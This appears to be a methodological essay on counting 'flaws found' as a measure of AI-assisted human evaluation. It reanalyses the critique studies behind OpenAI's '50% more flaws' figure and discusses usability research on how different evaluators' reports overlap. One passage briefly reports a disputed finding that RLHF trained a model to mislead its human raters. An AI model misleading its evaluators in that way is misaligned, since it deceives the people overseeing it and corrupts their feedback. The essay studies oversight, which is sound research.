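# Counting flaws found as an outcome measure for AI-assisted human evaluation

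## What does it mean to say that AI help finds more flaws?

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person, called a rater, judges a piece of work, usually one written by an AI model, with help from a model. The help often consists of critiques, which are comments that each point out a supposed flaw, such as a false statement or a missing fact. A model that writes critiques is called a critic. To test whether the help is useful, researchers often compare how many flaws assisted and unassisted raters find. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports a 50% gain for summaries. Such a figure can mean at least four different things, none of which is that raters judged the work more accurately.

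### Why people rate model outputs, and why it gets harder

Developers ask people for ratings because a good answer is hard to specify in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this practice routine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to respond to questions. People then say which answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the developer optimises the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If a rater wrongly prefers an answer, the reward model can learn that mistake and training can then push the language model towards similar answers.

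Raters make mistakes, and long material is one reason. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a model supplied an argument for one of the answers. Before the model had any RLHF training, raters were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

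Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF made the raters' errors more frequent, but this finding is doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have worked out the right answer. When they repaired one of the set-ups, RLHF made the model more accurate, though they did not repeat the study with human raters. This dispute is about RLHF's effect on the model, and checking a long passage in three minutes was already hard without RLHF.

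Short material is not easy to check either. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, and the raters could use the web. Individual raters reached the right verdict 75.1% of the time.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are harder to see. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), this is why the company's trainers find it increasingly difficult to compare ChatGPT's responses with each other. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that an automatic critic wrote a helpful critique less often when a stronger model had written the answer, even among answers in which people had already found a flaw. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for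 AI Safety* that outputs also grow longer and more complex with each generation of models.

Polish can make flaws harder to notice. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Expertise offers some protection, but only if it closely matches the topic. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, warns that non-specialists may overlook errors and omissions that a specialist would catch. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people with expertise near the topic deferred to a model's verdict more often than people whose expertise matched the topic closely.

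### Letting a model write the critique

Scalable oversight is research on supervising models whose work people struggle to judge. One of its simpler proposals is to use a critic, which only works if judging the critic's help is easier than judging the original work. Saunders and colleagues state this assumption and give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find.

An Alignment Forum post on the same research, also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, gives an example where the assumption clearly holds. A summary said that soldiers came to take a woman's mother in the winter of 1990, and the critic objected that they had taken her father. A rater who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect a mistake, but after reading the critique, the rater knows which passage to look up and can check it in a few seconds.

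The critic does not have to be right every time for this to work, since the rater can reject bad critiques. Some bad critiques allege a flaw that the answer does not have, which the rater can catch by checking the source. Others are nitpicks, which are true but trivial. Checking the source does not expose a nitpick, so the rater has to decide whether the point matters.

It is unclear how much developers use such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to bring critics into its rating work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, but its comments go to programmers who want to fix their code,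 not to people rating answers for training.

### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence on critiques comes from some version of a two-group experiment. One group of raters reviews a set of answers unaided, while another reviews the same answers with critiques on the screen. No rater should see the same answer twice, because a second reading is easier than a first. Each rater lists the flaws in an answer, and may also grade their severity (how much each one harms the answer) and rate the answer as a whole. The researchers then compare the number of flaws found per answer in the two groups.

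How assisted raters record flaws affects what the count means. Saunders and colleagues let raters adopt a model's critique with one click and edit it if they wished. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study of critics for computer code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) filled in the rater's review with the critic's comments beforehand, and the rater deleted, changed or added to them. In both designs, an assisted rater can "find" a flaw by agreeing that it is there. The help is supposed to work this way, but it also means that an assisted rater can add to the count with much less effort than an unassisted one, who has to notice the problem and write it up.

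A percentage also doesn't show the starting level. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 flaws per answer is a 50% gain, and so is going from 4 to 6.

### Four numbers with one name

Studies and news items use "flaws found" for any of the following:

- The reported count is the number of flaws that a rater writes down or accepts, before anyone checks them.
- The valid count is the number of reported flaws that a later check confirms.
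- The share of planted flaws caught covers only flaws that the researchers put into the answers on purpose, so that they know where to look.
- The share of answers in which the rater found any flaw treats an answer with one complaint and an answer with six as equal.

McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless." When the critic alleged a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of those cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% similarly poorly. Part of this gap comes from which answers people looked at again, because the 24% is a share of the answers the critic had flagged, which should be worse than average to begin with. The comparison therefore doesn't show that critiques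 quadrupled the detection rate.

Two ratios connect the four numbers. Recall is the share of the flaws present that the rater found. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. If an answer contains *N* flaws and the rater reports none of them twice, then

valid count = *N* × recall = reported count × precision

and therefore

reported count = *N* × recall / precision.

The second equation shows why the reported count needs careful interpretation. The count rises when recall rises, which is the desired result, but also when precision falls because raters list more things that are not wrong with the answer.

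Precision is easier to measure, because someone can check each report. Recall requires *N*, which nobody knows for an ordinary summary. Researchers have to approximate it with a reference list of known flaws or use planted flaws, whose number they know.

Critics tend to trade one ratio for the other. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to contain nitpicks and false flaws, and they say that they do not know which balance is best for RLHF. Trębacz and colleagues treat the trade as a matter of costs. In their account a comment on code is worth showing when

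P(correct) × saving > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. Then a comment saves time on average only if its chance of being correct is above 37.5%. One team gave up some recall in its deployed reviewer to get higher precision, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool.

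### One set of reports, four results

An invented example shows how much the four numbers can differ. Two raters, one with AI help and one without, review the same five summaries. Researchers have planted one serious flaw in each of summaries A to D, which also contain six minor flaws that nobody planted. Summary E has no flaws.

| Summary | Flaws present | Unassisted rater reports | Assisted rater reports |
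|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 planted, 2 minor | planted, 1 minor | planted, 2 minor |
| B | 1 planted, 1 minor | planted | planted, 1 false |
| C | 1 planted, 1 minor | 1 false | 1 minor, 1 false |
| D | 1 planted, 2 minor | 1 minor | 1 minor, 1 false |
| E | none | nothing | 1 false |

A truthful report of this experiment could give the improvement as 100%, 50%, 25% or zero, depending on the measure. With help, the number of reported flaws rose from 5 to 10, a gain of 100%, and the number of valid flaws rose from 4 to 6, a gain of 50%. The share of summaries in which the rater reported any flaw rose from 80% to 100%, a gain of 25%, but the additional summary was E, which has no flaws. Both raters caught two of the four planted flaws, so the help made no difference on that measure. Recall rose from 40% to 60%, while precision fell from 80% to 60%.

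Suppose the raters now accept or reject each summary. They should reject A to D, which all have a serious flaw, and accept E. Assume that a rater rejects a summary only on seeing what looks like a serious flaw, and that the only false flaw that looks serious is the one in E. The unassisted rater rejects A and B and accepts the rest, which is right three times out of five. The assisted rater rejects A, B and E and accepts the rest, which is right twice. If the assisted rater had judged the false flaw in E to be minor, both raters would have been right three times, and all four versions of "flaws found" would have been the same as before.

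### The count and the verdict

The decision to accept or reject an answer is an overall judgment, as is a rating or a choice between two answers. The overall judgment is what gets used. In RLHF, for example, the reward model learns from people's preferences, so a flaw that a rater noticed affects training only if it changed the rater's preference. Similarly, a flaw that an editor notices in a summary matters mainly if it changes the decision to publish.

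Wen and colleagues write *R*\* for what the developer truly wants, such as a correct answer, and *R*<sup>human</sup> for the evaluation a person gives under time pressure. Critiques improve training data if they bring *R*<sup>human</sup> closer to *R*\*. A count of flaws measures a step the rater takes in reaching *R*<sup>human</sup>, rather than either of these quantities.

Saunders and colleagues call finding critiques "an important subtask of evaluating answer quality", and they chose it partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure there. They had first asked raters to compare answers, but found that harder to work with. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would train models on ratings made with and without critiques and compare the results. Because that is too expensive, they assume that catching more bugs leads to better models, but they note that this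 assumption could fail because AI critics may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

Other researchers score raters' verdicts instead of counting the flaws they find. Jain and colleagues checked whether raters correctly called a sentence accurate or inaccurate, and Shi and colleagues scored verdicts similarly across eight datasets. They could do this because every item came with a reference answer. A summary of a short story has no reference answer, and two careful readers may disagree about whether it deserves a five or a six out of seven. Counting flaws is attractive for this kind of work, but this is also where it is hardest to tell whether raters who find more flaws reach better verdicts.

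## Where does the "50% more flaws" result come from?

The best-known count of flaws comes from an experiment at OpenAI that Saunders and colleagues published in June 2022. Raters who saw a critic's output entered about 50% more comments on summaries than raters who worked alone. The figure counts flaws that raters reported, and it depended a good deal on what the researchers showed raters and asked them to do.

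### The set-up

The task was topic-based summarisation, which means summarising one aspect of a text instead of the whole. For example, one question was what an article says about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. OpenAI's contractors wrote the questions about short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news), and tried to pick topics that a keyword search would not be enough to answer. Summaries were at most a paragraph long. Contractors usually included one question that the passage did not address, for which the correct response was to leave the summary blank.

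For the experiment, the researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), longer than any the critic had trained on. They wanted long passages "in order to observe a larger effect from assistance". That is reasonable in a first demonstration, but it means the 50% comes from a setting where assistance had a good chance of making a difference.

Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Two raters reviewed each summary, one with help and one without, so each question needed six raters, none of whom had seen the passage before.

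The critic was the same model that wrote the model summaries. Its training data included about 15,000 critiques that OpenAI's contractors wrote of topic-based summaries, and about 42,000 of their judgments on whether a critique was helpful. For each summary, the researchers sampled eight critiques with varying amounts of randomness and removed duplicates. They sorted the rest by a helpfulness score, which is the model's estimate of how likely a person is to call the critique valid and helpful. Assisted raters saw the list with the scores and clicked a "use" button to adopt a critique.

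The researchers made the critic write critiques even when a summary was perfect, because the helpfulness score could help filter out bad critiques afterwards. Assisted raters therefore always had a list of supposed flaws to consider, even for a good summary.

The researchers told both groups to write as many different critiques as they could think of, and to read only as much of the passage as they needed to do so. Raters had no time limit, and the researchers asked them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. Raters also marked each flaw's severity and category (such as missing or false information), and rated the summary from 1 to 7.

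### What raters reported

The count rose for all three kinds of summary. In its announcement, OpenAI reported a 50% rise for the model-written ones. For these, the paper also gives the share of summaries in which raters reported any flaw, which went from 54% without help to 78% with it, a relative rise of 44%. The average number of flaws per criticised summary must therefore have risen by only about 4% (1.5 divided by 1.44 is about 1.04), so almost all of the gain came from raters finding flaws in more summaries.

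Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came from the critic's list. For every 100 flaws that unassisted raters reported, assisted raters reported about 150. They took about 100 of these from the list, editing only 15.3% of them, and wrote about 50 themselves, half as many as unassisted raters wrote. Some of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs to write up a flaw that is already on the list. But the total doesn't show how hard raters kept looking once they had worked through the critic's suggestions.

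Reports of missing information rose most, and reports of false statements rose less. A paragraph about a 2,000-word article has to leave out nearly everything, so a rater told to list every flaw can usually find one more omission. In the Isle of Man example, the model's summary listed the Treasury's duties, and the unassisted rater reported no flaws. The assisted rater accepted a critique that the summary didn't mention that the Treasury is the government's finance department. The summary did omit this, but the question was about the Treasury's responsibilities. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques raters found with help were unimportant or nit-picky.

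### Four critiques or eight

Earlier in the project, the researchers had tested how much the length of the list matters. Some raters saw no critiques, some saw four and some saw eight.

| Critiques shown | Flaws reported per summary | Gain over no help | Minutes per summary | Minutes per reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | – | 6.27 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 43% | 5.82 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 77% | 6.26 | 4.8 |

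The researchers could have reported a gain of 43% by showing four critiques or 77% by showing eight. In the final experiment, they also showed eight, but the gain was about 50%. Saunders and colleagues do not explain why the two eight-critique results differ, and some of the difference could be chance. If the groups are independent, the range within one standard error is about 30% to 57% for the 43% gain and about 61% to 93% for the 77% gain. The increase in flaws found between four and eight critiques is probably real, since the additional 0.25 flaws are more than twice their standard error.

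A simple formula shows what goes into such a percentage. Let *r* be the number of flaws that an unassisted rater reports per summary, *n* the number of critiques on display, and *a* the average number of additional flaws per displayed critique. Then

gain = *n* × *a* / *r*.

With four critiques, *a* was 0.08, and with eight it was 0.07. At 0.07, about 14 critiques had to be displayed to add one flaw to the count. Only *a* depends directly on how useful the critiques are, but it also rises if raters become less choosy. The researchers choose *n*, and there was no sign in the test that the count had levelled off at eight critiques.

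The starting count *r* depends on the summaries and on how raters work without help. Here it was low, so an additional 0.57 flaws per summary was a 77% gain. If unassisted raters had reported three flaws per summary, the same increase would have been a 19% gain.

A few summaries can also have a large effect on averages this low. The paper prints the reviews for ten questions, drawn at random from those where every assisted rater used at least one critique. On the ten model-written summaries, unassisted raters reported 8 flaws and assisted raters 16. Seven of the eight additional flaws came from two summaries, one about asynchronous programming and one about a story set in an elevator. Unassisted raters reported no flaws in either, while assisted raters reported three in one and four in the other. On the other eight summaries, the totals were 8 and 9. Ten examples are weak evidence, and choosing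 only questions where every assisted rater used a critique favours assistance.

Error counts can be hard to reproduce for other reasons too. *A bad way to measure hallucination* (Reiter, 2023) describes a workshop where teams repeated published human evaluation experiments. The least replicable one had asked crowd workers to read sentences and count the errors in them. OpenAI's raters were hourly contractors whose work the company occasionally checked, which may have made their counts more consistent. Saunders and colleagues warn that their set-up may be difficult to replicate because it needs large models and a lot of human data. They released the results, including the critiques that raters saw and used, so other researchers can at least redo the count.

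### Other ways to raise the count

In many cases, the critic surely pointed raters to real problems they would have missed, which would raise the count. But parts of the design could also raise it even where this didn't happen.

One possible source of the increase is the instruction to list as many critiques as possible. An unassisted rater who notices that a summary leaves out a small detail may not consider this a flaw, or may not bother to write it up. If the same detail appears on screen as a finished critique, a rater told to be exhaustive has little reason to leave it out. The assistance then makes the rater more likely to report the detail without telling them anything new. A count doesn't separate flaws that unassisted raters missed from flaws they noticed but didn't report.

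A reasonable reply is that unassisted raters had the same instruction to list everything and as much time as they liked, and in the earlier test they still reported less than one flaw per summary. If they left out small flaws, they were ignoring the instruction. But people told to list everything still have to decide what counts as a flaw, and a list of eight critiques gives them an idea of what the researchers might want.

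The "use" button also matters because it lets assisted raters report a critique they are unsure about with little effort. Saunders and colleagues worried that raters might accept invalid critiques this way, but their check on the misleading summaries found little sign of it. Raters might still use a valid critique that they would not have thought worth writing themselves. They do not seem to have relied heavily on the helpfulness scores. In the printed examples, they used critiques with scores as low as 0.04, which means the model rated them very unlikely to be helpful.

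In the code study by McAleese and colleagues, accepting comments was even easier, because the reviews were pre-filled and a contractor who did nothing accepted every comment. Contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often edited them or added their own. The researchers could again control the length of the critic's output, by adjusting how strongly the software favoured longer critiques. The standard version commented on four passages of code on average.

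The same study suggests that people without help often find fewer flaws because they write less. When McAleese and colleagues looked at why contractors caught fewer planted bugs than the critics did, they put shorter reviews first, ahead of gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, so they were probably not rushing. Some may have stopped once they had found what seemed to be the main problem.

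A side experiment by Saunders and colleagues gives some evidence on whether making critiques easier to check raises the count. They retrained the critic to supply supporting quotes, which the interface highlighted when a rater clicked on a critique. The quotes saved raters a little under a minute but did not change the number of flaws they reported. (Highlighting the longest strings of text that the critique shared with the material saved almost as much time.) The unchanged number fits the idea that the count depends mostly on which critiques are on the list. It isn't conclusive, because easier checking could lead raters to accept some critiques and reject others, and the two effects could cancel out.

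Finally, the critic learned from the same pool of contractors who served as raters, so its critiques tended to resemble what another contractor would have written and to follow the pool's habits about what counts as a flaw. Saunders and colleagues say they were essentially using their models to get raters "to be more careful at the base task". They also think the critic was unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

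On this view, seeing the critic's list is a bit like reading several colleagues' notes before starting a review. The counting experiment had no third group of raters who saw critiques by other people. Such a group would have shown how much of the gain comes from having any list at all. Human critiques might well have raised the count more than the critic's did, since raters in a separate test judged them helpful substantially more often.

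### Did assisted raters just take longer?

Since raters had no time limit, a higher count could reflect more work. Saunders and colleagues conclude that assistance did not appreciably affect the time taken. They left out sessions of more than an hour, which probably included breaks or timer faults. Among the rest, assisted raters took slightly longer, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the number of flaws reported. Each additional flaw was associated with about one more minute of work. In the earlier test, raters who saw four critiques may have been faster than unassisted raters, but the 27-second difference is about the size of its standard error.

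These results make it unlikely that assisted raters found more only because they worked much longer. But one early reader, though encouraged by the study overall, found the time comparison unsatisfying, with good reason. Help changes the number of flaws raters report, so controlling for that number distorts the comparison. The adjusted comparison matches an ordinary assisted review with an unassisted review that was unusually productive, perhaps because the rater was more careful or the summary was worse.

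The two groups also spent their time differently. Unassisted raters read the material and wrote critiques, while assisted raters also had to read the critic's list but could do some of their reporting with a click. With equal total time, assisted raters could have checked the passage more carefully, because they saved time on writing, or less carefully, because reading the list took up some of the time.

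The figure of one minute per additional flaw doesn't show that unassisted raters could have caught up by working longer. Raters who saw eight critiques reported 0.57 more flaws than unassisted raters, or 35 seconds of work at that rate. But a bad summary may both take longer to review and give the rater more to report, and raters who had already stopped looking might not find anything in the next half-minute. A better test would give both groups the same fixed amount of time, or ask unassisted raters to review each summary again and see what they add.

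Saving time may matter more on harder tasks. Saunders and colleagues point out that raters needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so assistance could save them little time. If an unassisted review takes a day, a critic could be valuable for the time it saves, even if it doesn't help reviewers find more flaws.

### How others have used the figure

Later accounts have often left out the conditions behind the number. The paper says that raters found about 50% more "critiques", a word that could describe a count of comments. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that raters found 50% more flaws, which suggests that each comment identified a real problem. OpenAI did mention there that raters saw eight critiques, and it stressed that people find this kind of summary fairly easy to evaluate.

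Ten weeks later the figure appeared in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which sets out the company's strategy for making AI systems follow human intentions. It says that critical comments increase "the flaws humans find in model outputs by 50% on average" on a summarisation task. It omits the number of critiques and the instruction to list as many flaws as possible. It also presents the result as an example of helping people with tasks too difficult for them to evaluate directly. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, list the easiness of their task as a limitation and warn that positive results on an easier task might not carry over to harder ones.

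The preprint of *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of datasets in which experts marked the errors in long answers, also omits these conditions when it repeats the figure of about 50% more flaws, though it calls the tasks relatively simple. In the shorter conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) still cite the study but leave out the number. In OpenAI's follow-up on code, McAleese and colleagues used other measures. Contractors scored each critique on whether it missed any clear and severe problem and whether it caught a particular bug the researchers already knew about.

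## When do two reports describe the same flaw?

To count flaws, researchers have to decide where one flaw ends and the next begins, because one comment can contain two complaints and two comments can make the same complaint in different words. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters reviewed two nearly identical summaries of what Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs do. Both summaries left out some duties of each body. An unassisted rater reported this as two flaws, one for each body. An assisted rater adopted a critique that covered both bodies in one sentence, so nearly the same omissions counted as one flaw.

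When counting flaws, researchers may split comments into single points, merge repeats within one rater's list, match reports across raters, and match reports to a reference list. An average number of flaws per rater, such as the one behind the 50% figure, depends only on splitting and merging. The number of different flaws a group found also depends on matching across raters, and recall depends on matching to the reference list.

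### Splitting and merging within one list

Saunders and colleagues collected critiques to train their critic and told contractors to keep them "relatively atomic", meaning that a critique should not combine unrelated issues. This leaves a lot to judgement, since two missing duties of one ministry are clearly related but are also two missing facts.

The printed reviews from the counting experiment contain entries that a stricter reader would merge. One assisted rater wrote that a summary should say that a woman in an elevator was an old acquaintance of the man there, then entered as a separate flaw that she knew his name and may have broken off contact eight years earlier. Another assisted rater listed both that a summary contained irrelevant information and that its sentence about a man's sister was irrelevant. Merging these two pairs would reduce the assisted raters' total for the ten model-written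 summaries from 16 to 14, and their gain from 100% to 75%. Splitting entries would raise the total in at least one case, where an assisted rater listed two missing events as a single flaw.

The critic's own list can also contain repeats, even after de-duplication. Samples from a related test, in which people judged whether critiques were helpful, suggest that the software removed little more than exact copies. One summary misspelled "principles" as "principals". All five critiques left after de-duplication were about that word, and two of them differed only by a full stop. People marked three of the five as helpful. A rater who adopted those three would report three flaws for one spelling mistake.

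Another summary in the same test described a woman's family. People marked six of its eight critiques as helpful. Four of the six were about the summary not naming her children, one was about it not mentioning that she had two sons and two daughters, and one was about both. The six critiques therefore covered two missing facts, and one added sentence would supply both.

These samples show that a list of eight critiques can contain far fewer than eight ideas. Raters in the counting experiment may well have skipped such repeats, so we can't conclude from the samples that repeats inflated the 50% figure. Saunders and colleagues first tried a model that wrote a whole list at once, which might have repeated itself less, but they switched to single critiques to keep the set-up simple.

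### From 160 reports to 32 matches

Researchers in usability testing, who study how easily people can use a website or program, have worked on these decisions for decades. In *Heuristic evaluation* (Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir, 2007), twenty evaluators, nearly all of them computer science students, inspected a web portal for sharing teaching materials and reported 160 problems. A usability specialist discarded 12 reports that were incomprehensible or that repeated something the same evaluator had already reported. The specialist then merged different evaluators' reports of the same problem, which reduced the remaining 148 reports to 85 distinct problems.

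To find out which of these affected users, the researchers watched ten people use the portal. These sessions produced 125 reports, which the specialist merged into 58 problems. The specialist then compared each of the 85 predicted problems with all 58 observed ones, repeated the comparison in reverse, and found 32 matches. The inspection had therefore found 32 of the 58 problems that users ran into, or 55%. A different specialist might have merged or matched more or fewer reports and arrived at a different percentage.

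In this study, the specialist counted a problem twice if users met it in two different parts of the portal. A similar choice arises with summaries, where getting the same name wrong three times could count as one flaw or three.

The evaluators filled in a form with separate fields for where a problem was, what difficulty it might cause and what was wrong in the design. Hvannberg and colleagues wanted the fields to make matching more reliable, because people who inspect an interface often describe causes, while reports from user tests often describe effects. Raters of summaries can also describe the same flaw differently. For the summary that named the mother instead of the father, one rater may report a false statement and another may report that the summary leaves out the father.

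### Right place or right diagnosis?

Matching reports to a reference list requires deciding how much a report has to get right. Saunders and colleagues left this to the contractors who had written the misleading summaries. Each noted the intended flaw and later judged whether other raters had found it. Some of these judgements must have been hard. One misleading summary wrongly connected a man's recklessness with a move into a silver bus. An unassisted rater wrote only that the summary "misconstrues certain details of the text", which is true but may refer to some other detail.

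In another case, the summary of an article about religious prohibitions left out the two most central to the story, which were about a convert's clothing and uncovered hair. An assisted rater called a different sentence inaccurate and mentioned the two prohibitions while explaining why. This rater would be counted as missing the flaw if reports are matched by the sentence they criticise, but could get credit for it if they are matched by content.

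*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice can affect results. In the experiment, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day week and then judged eight short passages based on the same sources. Four of the passages had a flaw, either an evidence error, which misrepresented a source, or a reasoning error, which drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. Participants said whether each passage was sound and, if not, which type of error it contained.

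For the essay, one group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third used Engage-to-Unlock, which would discuss the essay from the start but would write text only after the participant had stated a position and an argument for it. The fourth used the same system with a timer in place of this condition. Nobody had AI help with the passages, so the experiment does not test critiques. It is useful here because the same judgements are scored by a loose rule, which requires only that the participant call the flawed passage flawed, and by a strict rule, which also requires them to name the right type of error.

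| Help with the essay | Flaws detected | Detected flaws classified correctly | Flaws detected and classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage-to-Unlock | 48.8% | 90.4% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 49.0% | 78.1% | 38.3% |
| Timer | 53.5% | 83.6% | 44.7% |

The detection rates follow from the other two columns. The Engage-to-Unlock and chatbot groups did equally well by the loose rule, while the Engage-to-Unlock group found about 15% more flaws by the strict rule, though not a statistically significant difference. The difference in classifying detected flaws was significant, but Su and colleagues caution that the groups may have detected different flaws, some easier to classify than others. Even the strict rule is fairly lenient, because a participant who guesses between two types will be right half the time.

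Which rule is better depends on what the reports are for. Someone correcting a bad answer needs the exact diagnosis, but someone who only has to reject it may not. In studies of critiques, a strict rule probably favours assisted raters, because the critiques they adopt often spell out the problem, while an unassisted rater who has seen the same problem may write only a few words about it.

### How much evaluators overlap

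People who review the same work usually report different flaws. In usability research this is called the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators recordings of the same four test sessions. Together the evaluators found 93 problems, but only 20% of these were found by all four, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator.

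Experience does not remove the effect. When nine usability professionals analysed the same recordings for Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, each reported on average 33% of the problems that the nine reported between them. (This share depends partly on the size of the group, since each additional evaluator can lengthen the joint list.)

Whole teams differ as well. In CUE-4, an experiment run by Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries, 17 professional teams evaluated the website of a New York hotel and reported 340 different problems. Of these, 205 appeared in only one team's report, including 61 serious or critical ones. Only nine appeared in more than half of the reports. Eight teams inspected the site themselves and nine tested it with users. When Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) reanalysed the results in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*,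 they found no significant differences between the two approaches.

With so little overlap, the total depends heavily on how a group combines its lists. Lauesen and Musgrove distinguish a combined list, which includes once every problem that anyone reported, from a common list, which includes only the problems that everyone accepts. The four evaluators' combined list has 93 problems, but all four independently found only about 19 of them.

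A standard measure of overlap is any-two agreement. For two evaluators it is

agreement = problems that both reported / problems that at least one reported,

and researchers average this over all possible pairs. The average was only 4.3% for the 20 evaluators of the teaching portal. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies by Hertzum and Jacobsen, gives averages from 5% to 65%.

Some of this disagreement arises because people notice different things, and some comes from the matching. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators match the problems from their usability tests, first individually and then in teams, while ten experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40% and was similar whichever group did the matching, but the three groups disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. Two analysts can therefore report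 the same amount of overlap while merging different reports. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest treating matching as a way to make sense of problems, without assuming that a correct answer exists.

The instructions for matching also change the outcome. For *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same two researchers gave 52 novices one set of problem descriptions and assigned each person one of four matching techniques. One technique had people group problems with similar solutions, and another had them group problems while setting priorities for the application's owner. People using different techniques formed different numbers of groups and put different problems together. The instructions would also matter for the family summary. The missing names and the missing sons and daughters are one flaw if problems that a single edit can fix count as one,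 but two if each missing fact counts separately.

Letting people discuss the matches appeared to improve agreement in the study with 50 novices, but people may agree because they have persuaded each other. According to *Problems of Consolidating Usability Problems* (2008), ten novices grouped reports too leniently when they merged them collaboratively. This left fewer problems and made some look more frequent and more severe than they should have.

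### Do models agree about duplicates?

Models could do this work faster, but there is little evidence on how well they agree. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) tests its author's own method for reviewing software designs, in which a model examines a design from up to nineteen angles. Across twelve projects, the model produced 1,100 findings and judged that they described 1,029 distinct defects. Three other judges, apparently also models, then looked for duplicates without knowing which angle had produced a finding or which findings the first model had marked as duplicates. If two findings count as the same whenever any of the four judges said so, 668 defects remain, 35% fewer than the first model counted.

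Moreira calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The values ranged from 0.11 to 0.34. They are low partly because some judges marked many more duplicates than others. The first model marked 71 pairs of reports as duplicates, while one of the other judges marked 340, including 63% of the first model's. Even if that judge had marked all 71, kappa would have been only about 0.34, because the judge also marked hundreds of pairs that the first model had not.

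Differences in strictness don't fully explain why the judges disagreed. One judge, a compressed version of a model, marked 87 pairs as the same defect, but the full version of that model marked only 17 of those pairs. Moreira mainly wanted to know whether each angle found at least one defect that the others missed, and each did, whichever judge did the merging. The total count is more sensitive to how reports are merged, as its fall from 1,029 to 668 shows.

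### More flaws each, fewer between them

Matching flaws across raters can show an effect of assistance that doesn't appear in the average number of flaws per rater. Suppose a summary has twelve flaws, A to L, and two groups of three raters review it, one with the critic's help and one without. The critic shows every assisted rater the same five critiques, about flaws A, B, C, E and K. Each assisted rater adopts all five and finds one more flaw alone.

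| | Unassisted group | Assisted group |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, E, K, D |
| Second rater | A, E, F, G | A, B, C, E, K, F |
| Third rater | B, H, I, J | A, B, C, E, K, H |
| Flaws per rater | 4 | 6 |
| Distinct flaws in the group | 10 | 8 |
| Any-two agreement | 10% | 71% |

Each assisted rater reports 50% more flaws, but the group finds 20% fewer distinct ones. The assisted raters also agree much more because they saw the same list, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they are more reliable. Assistance could instead increase the number of distinct flaws if the critic pointed out several that no unassisted rater had noticed, or if each rater saw a different list.

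Saunders and colleagues can't show which of these happens in practice, because only one assisted rater reviewed each summary. When one person rates each answer, as in that experiment, the number of flaws each rater finds is the relevant figure anyway. The total found by the group matters when several people review the same work, as in peer review.

Matching can also exaggerate the narrowing. Raters seldom edit the critiques they adopt, so two raters who adopt the same critique will often submit identical reports, which are easy to match. Two unassisted raters who notice the same flaw will describe it in their own words, and the person matching the reports may count it as two flaws. The unassisted group would then seem to have found more distinct flaws than it did. Hiding which group a report came from is sensible but doesn't solve this problem, because the error comes from differences in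 wording.

### Estimating what nobody found

Researchers can also use the overlap between the flaws two raters found to estimate how many flaws a summary has, including those that neither rater found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

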